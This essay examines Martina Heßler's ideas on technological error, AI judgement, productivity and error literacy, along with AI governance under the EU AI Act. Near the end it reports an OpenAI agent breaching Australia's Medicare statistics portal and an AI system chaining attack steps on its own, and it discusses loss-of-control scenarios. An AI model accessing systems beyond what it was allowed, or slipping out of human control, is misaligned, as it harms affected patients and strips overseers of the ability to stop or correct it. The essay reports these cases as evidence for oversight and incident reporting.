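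Forecasting is a good test of Heßler's point about judgement, since it requires people to weigh incomplete evidence about unfamiliar situations. The forecaster Robert de Neufville wrote in 2025 that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters. A year later, in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) thought they were close. He works with an AI forecasting company, but the results of a tournament run by the forecasting platform Metaculus support his view. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Wilson (2026) reports that a team of ten professionals beat the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The gap had been about 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. The four best individual forecasters were still human. It is no longer safe to assume that judgement in general separates people from machines, though these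 results don't show that a bot could have sorted out the screws in Hall 54.

Software development looks more like Hall 54. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026) reports that AI was writing most of Google DeepMind's production code, yet about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) summarises an Ars Technica report from the same month on a study of coding agents. Developers produced more code but no more finished software, because people had to review all the code. Both findings support Heßler's observation that automation creates new work for the people who remain. They do not show how many people will remain, and in Wolfsburg there were a thousand fewer workers after automation.

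The economist Jason Furman, in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026), calls the signs of productivity gains from AI in the United States "debatable and not large". On this evidence, General Electric's promise of prosperity through automation has yet to come true for AI on a large scale. AI also cannot have replaced a large part of the workforce already, because the same output from far fewer workers would show up as a jump in productivity. Furman's assessment covers the effects so far, and companies may need more time to reorganise around the new systems.

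Productivity figures also give little information about who gains and who loses. Rinne and Zimmermann describe a study of industrial robots that found higher productivity and no overall loss of employment, but also signs that less qualified workers had lost hours and pay. With AI, beginners could lose out. For example, a software company could keep a person involved in 88% of its code changes but give all of that work to experienced staff and stop hiring graduates.

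## AI errors, public understanding and governance

A software company that has people check the code its AI writes relies on them to notice when the AI is wrong. But in Heßler's view, both users and developers often don't understand how their machines go wrong.

### A new era of technological error

Heßler tells Scharf that a new era of technological error began in the 1970s and 1980s, when software spread and technical systems became larger and more complex. In the abstract of a talk in Graz, published in Universität Graz's *HFDT Brown-Bag Forum mit Martina Heßler*, she argues that technical errors became "normal" in the second half of the 20th century. She contrasts this with the usual view among cultural scholars of technology, who treat an accident as the "dark side" of progress, a sudden interruption to machines that otherwise run smoothly. She adds that developers already know that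 errors are normal, but the wider public is less aware of it.

She relies here on Charles Perrow, who argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that serious accidents are unavoidable in systems whose parts affect each other in ways the designers did not foresee, and in which one failure leads to the next too quickly for anyone to step in. His leading example was the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in 1979. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape, but a light in the control room indicated only that the valve had received the signal to close. The operators believed it was shut and reduced the emergency cooling because they thought the reactor had too much water. Perrow also warned that extra safety devices can make matters worse, because they add parts that can interact.

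Perrow's argument supports Heßler's point about complex systems better than it supports her date. Steam boilers exploded and trains collided throughout the 19th century, so machines did not start failing in the 1970s. Software introduced a different kind of failure. A burst boiler is obvious to everyone nearby and usually leaves other boilers intact, whereas a flaw in a program can go unnoticed for years and is present on every computer that runs the program.

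### Why AI errors are different

Heßler finds AI unpredictable and its mistakes hard to spot. She also argues in her book that people need to have a new discussion about what a technological error is.

Heßler tells Scharf that AI's errors are inherent to the system and that people need to understand the statistics behind them. Invented references in chatbot answers are a good example. A language model produces likely sequences of words, and the same process yields both real book titles and false ones. A false title is therefore not a sign that the model is broken in the way a pocket calculator is when it gives 5 for 2 plus 2, where a technician can look for the fault. The false title looks just like a real one, so the reader has to look it up, and asking the same question again may produce a different answer.

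It can also be unclear whether something is an error. Suppose a bank trains a system on its past lending decisions, and the system rejects more applicants from poor districts. Even if it has reproduced the bank's earlier decisions perfectly, people who think those decisions were unfair will call the result an error, unlike those who only wanted to predict them. Heßler developed her view that an error exists only relative to a standard for people, but it applies equally well to machines.

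The break with older machines is less sharp than this suggests. Heßler herself tells Scharf that developers in the 1970s already sometimes did not know what had gone wrong with their software. But they could hope to find a faulty line and correct it, whereas a language model has no single line that makes it invent a book title. An unpredictable machine can also be reliable. Nobody can predict every move of a Waymo car, yet the company's cars have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers.

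### Experts in malfunction

Heßler uses "error literacy" to mean the ability to understand what kinds of error a technology makes, why it makes them and when they matter. She has given two different answers on whether people have it.

When Scharf asks whether dealing with errors makes people experts, Heßler answers "Absolutely" and cites the media scholar Lisa Nakamura, who said that we have become experts in malfunctioning and should be proud of it. Heßler's *Expert:innen des Nichtfunktionierens* (2025), the abstract of a talk in Bern that October, starts from the same remark but reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. She argues that the new era has led less to error literacy than to new forms of not knowing and not understanding, among developers as well as users.

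Both answers can be right, because getting round a fault and understanding it are different skills. Heßler gives Scharf three examples from her recent experience. An app rejected the security code of her credit card, a form for uploading an invoice offered only the category "company", and her computer would not start because its battery was flat. Most people become experts at getting round such faults by trying again, picking the wrong category or finding a charger, but they never discover why the app rejected the code.

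But people can only work around a fault if they notice it, and a false statement in a fluent summary is easier to miss than a computer that won't start. The skills people gained from fifty years of crashes and frozen screens may therefore help them little with chatbots. Heßler seems to regard the matter as open. The title of her Bern talk ended in a question mark, and in the call for papers for her section's 2027 conference, TU Darmstadt asks whether malfunction is a nuisance, a new expertise or "the new normal".

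To help people learn, Heßler recommends Katharina Zweig's book *Die KI war's* ("It was the AI"), in which Zweig explains how AI's errors arise and urges readers to weigh carefully where to use it. She also likes the French theorist Paul Virilio's idea of a Museum of Accidents. Virilio thought that every technology brings its own kind of failure. Visitors to the museum would compare the causes and consequences of accidents such as railway crashes and nuclear accidents. Heßler adds that they would see how many errors have no consequences, and so get better at judging when an error matters.

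This last skill, knowing for example that a wrong dose matters more than a clumsy sentence, will probably stay useful the longest, because advice about particular errors goes out of date quickly. A few years ago people learned to recognise AI pictures by counting the fingers, and anyone who still relies on this will often be fooled.

### Openness, modest promises and visible limits

In Baden-Württemberg, an administrative system had recorded 1,440 teaching posts as filled although nobody was teaching in them. Heßler finds it remarkable that this went unnoticed for so long, and she tells Scharf that the cause is still unclear. She says the public rarely learns how such errors happen, but society needs openness to become aware of software errors. She wants researchers and journalists to keep pressing for that openness.

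Better-informed users might not have caught this error. A head teacher may know that her own school is short of staff, but not that a list kept elsewhere shows the missing teacher as present. To find the error, somebody would have to compare the list with another source, such as the payroll.

Heßler also wants companies to stop promising perfection. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike stopped computers around the world, including at airports and hospitals. According to Heßler, the company publicly promised that this would never happen again. She thinks nobody can keep such a promise, and that the company should have explained how manufacturers and users can prepare for the next failure. Her advice is practical, since a hospital is more likely to keep printed drug charts and practise using them if it expects its computers to fail now and then. CrowdStrike's software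 was meant to protect other software, so the outage fits Heßler's picture of people adding machines to control machines.

Heßler's third request is that designers make a machine's fallibility visible, which takes more than removing the cartoon eyes from delivery vehicles. She finds ChatGPT's short disclaimer inadequate. One weakness is that it applies equally to every answer, so it doesn't help users decide which ones to check. A more useful design might mark the sentences for which the chatbot has found no source. Heßler leaves such details to designers, who she thinks should work with psychologists and sociologists.

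Heßler's proposal might make chatbots seem more human, which is the opposite of what she wants. She tells Scharf that people tend to feel for a machine when it makes an error and treat it as human, as they do with a robot vacuum cleaner tangled in cables. They might react the same way to a chatbot that kept admitting its mistakes. Designers would have to show its limits in a less personal way, perhaps with a figure for how often it is wrong on similar questions.

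### Leaving the stone

Heßler's most radical suggestion is that Sisyphus leave the stone, which means choosing a simpler or non-technical solution instead of adding another machine. In the introduction to her book, she says she will ask in the conclusion whether her Sisyphus is happy, as Albert Camus imagined, or would be happier if he gave up this constant escalation.

Perrow was more specific about what to give up. He considered how much harm an accident could do and how easily society could manage without the technology. He concluded that people should abandon nuclear power, restrict some other technologies and merely improve the rest, such as air travel. Heßler gives Scharf no such list for AI, which makes it hard to know what to give up.

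Restraint is easiest for organisations that don't lose customers by it. A school authority can ask every school once a year how many teachers it has without losing pupils to a rival authority. But if a company that sells AI holds back a more complex product and its competitor doesn't, customers can go to the competitor, and the world gets the complex product anyway. The company may still have reasons to hold back, such as customers who will pay more for reliability or a fear of lawsuits. Where being first is worth a lot of money, though, an appeal to pause is unlikely to work without a rule that binds all competitors.

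Lawmakers can make such rules. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the EU's AI Act in July, bans AI systems intended for making realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. A company that declines to build such a system therefore shouldn't lose the European market to a less scrupulous rival. But few people would defend such a product, so the ban is weak evidence that governments could agree to stop something profitable and widely admired.

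Heßler proposes no regulation in the interview. She addresses designers, companies, researchers and journalists. She does not compare her proposals with European law or the Australian case described below, but these comparisons help to show how far her proposals would go in practice.

### The duty of AI literacy

The AI Act once required something close to error literacy. From February 2025, Article 4 obliged organisations that provide or use AI systems to ensure that their staff had a sufficient level of "AI literacy", according to data.europa.eu's *Helping citizens understand AI*. The European Commission later proposed to drop this obligation and leave only itself and the member states to encourage literacy. The European Parliament rejected that plan in March 2026, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas.

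The compromise has been in force since July 27, 2026. Organisations must now "take measures to support" the AI literacy of their staff, but do not have to guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level. Lawmakers made the change partly because of the burden on smaller companies. AI Campus' *EU AI Act* (2026), a notice from a German platform that offers courses on the subject, welcomes the change as pragmatic.

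A company can probably meet the new duty with a course that teaches its staff very little. The old wording was stricter, but companies probably could not have complied with it for the errors that concern Heßler. If developers themselves often do not understand these errors, as she argued in Bern, an employer can hardly ensure that its staff do. Article 4 does not require employers to test their staff, but they could at least measure progress by, for example, planting mistakes in an AI system's output and counting how many the staff find.

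The duty also covers only staff and others who operate AI on an organisation's behalf, not someone at home who asks a chatbot about a rash, whereas Heßler wants society as a whole to understand machine errors. Another clause in the amended act comes closer to her idea, though it too leaves out the public. When a company changes another company's AI system so that it counts as high-risk, the original provider must, where relevant, tell that company about "known limitations and failure modes". Providers can avoid this obligation by clearly specifying that nobody is to change their system into a high-risk one.

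### The Medicare breach

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent, a system that carries out tasks on its own, breached a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. OpenAI revealed this only in September, according to The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026). Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". OpenAI has said the breach was unintentional.

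Error literacy would not have helped Australian patients, because they were not using the agent and could not see what it did. They depended on OpenAI to notice and report the breach, and then on their own government. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that emails and text messages later revealed delays in Canberra as well. The case supports Heßler's call for openness, but researchers and journalists cannot secure it alone, because they can only investigate an incident once they have heard of it.

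The Australian government commissioned a review and said on November 10 that it accepted all 18 recommendations. *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), by Bot Mutiny, a website that tracks misbehaving AI, quotes the recommendation to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", including reports of "misaligned behaviour". The government is considering making it a criminal offence to fail to prevent such incidents. It also plans to set up an AI safety regulator, according to ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026).

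A reporting deadline would address the delay directly by giving companies less freedom to decide when to report. It would also turn Heßler's question about what counts as an error into a legal one. Officials can easily tell whether a car has crashed, but to decide whether an agent was "misaligned", they have to know what it should have done, and its instructions may not have covered the situation. If the law defines the term narrowly, companies can withhold embarrassing cases, but a broad definition could overwhelm the regulator with trivial reports.

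Bot Mutiny notes that the government published the review's recommendations but not its findings. There may be good security reasons for this, but Heßler's complaint that the public rarely learns how errors happen applies here to a government as well as a company.

### Loss of control

Heßler briefly mentions fears of a machine "take-over" in her book. She writes that books on the subject have recently flooded the market and that some of them depict an apocalyptic future. She treats these books as one form of resistance to supposedly superior machines. She also cites Armin Grunwald, who insists that people should not belittle themselves.

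It would be a mistake to conclude from the errors of real machines that the fear of superintelligence is as exaggerated as the old hope for perfect machines, and Heßler doesn't do so in her discussion of these books. Her argument could easily be extended that way, because a superintelligence that outdoes people at almost everything resembles the perfect machine of the old promises, except that it now inspires fear.

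Warnings about loss of control do not depend on the machine being perfect. The second *International AI Safety Report*, which experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio published in February 2026, describes loss of control as a situation in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and people have no clear way to regain it. The experts judged that the systems of the time lacked the necessary abilities but were improving in relevant areas, and they reported wide disagreement about how likely such an outcome is. A system that makes many mistakes could still get out of control in this sense if it were capable enough to do damage and hard to stop.

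In July, an expert quoted by Scimex (2026) similarly treated error as one source of danger from AI. The expert was discussing an AI system that had linked several steps of an attack without guidance, and worried less about malice than about weak safeguards around a very capable system. Even a narrowly defined goal, the expert argued, can lead an agent to do things its designers did not expect. The expert therefore called for tighter isolation during tests, close human supervision and a way to stop an agent immediately.

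Heßler and these experts agree that machines do not reliably do what their makers want, but they may differ over how reassuring the past is. Heßler tells Scharf that despite accidents and disasters, "overall, we manage technology quite well", and she points to the many methods engineers have developed for keeping flawed technology reliable. But engineers could develop those methods because people survived the failures, found the causes and repaired the machines. That experience helps little in estimating the risk of an irreversible failure. People who warn of such a failure have no past case to learn from either, which may be one reason experts disagree so widely. Smaller incidents such as the Medicare breach are among the few sources of evidence, and outsiders can learn from them only if companies report them.
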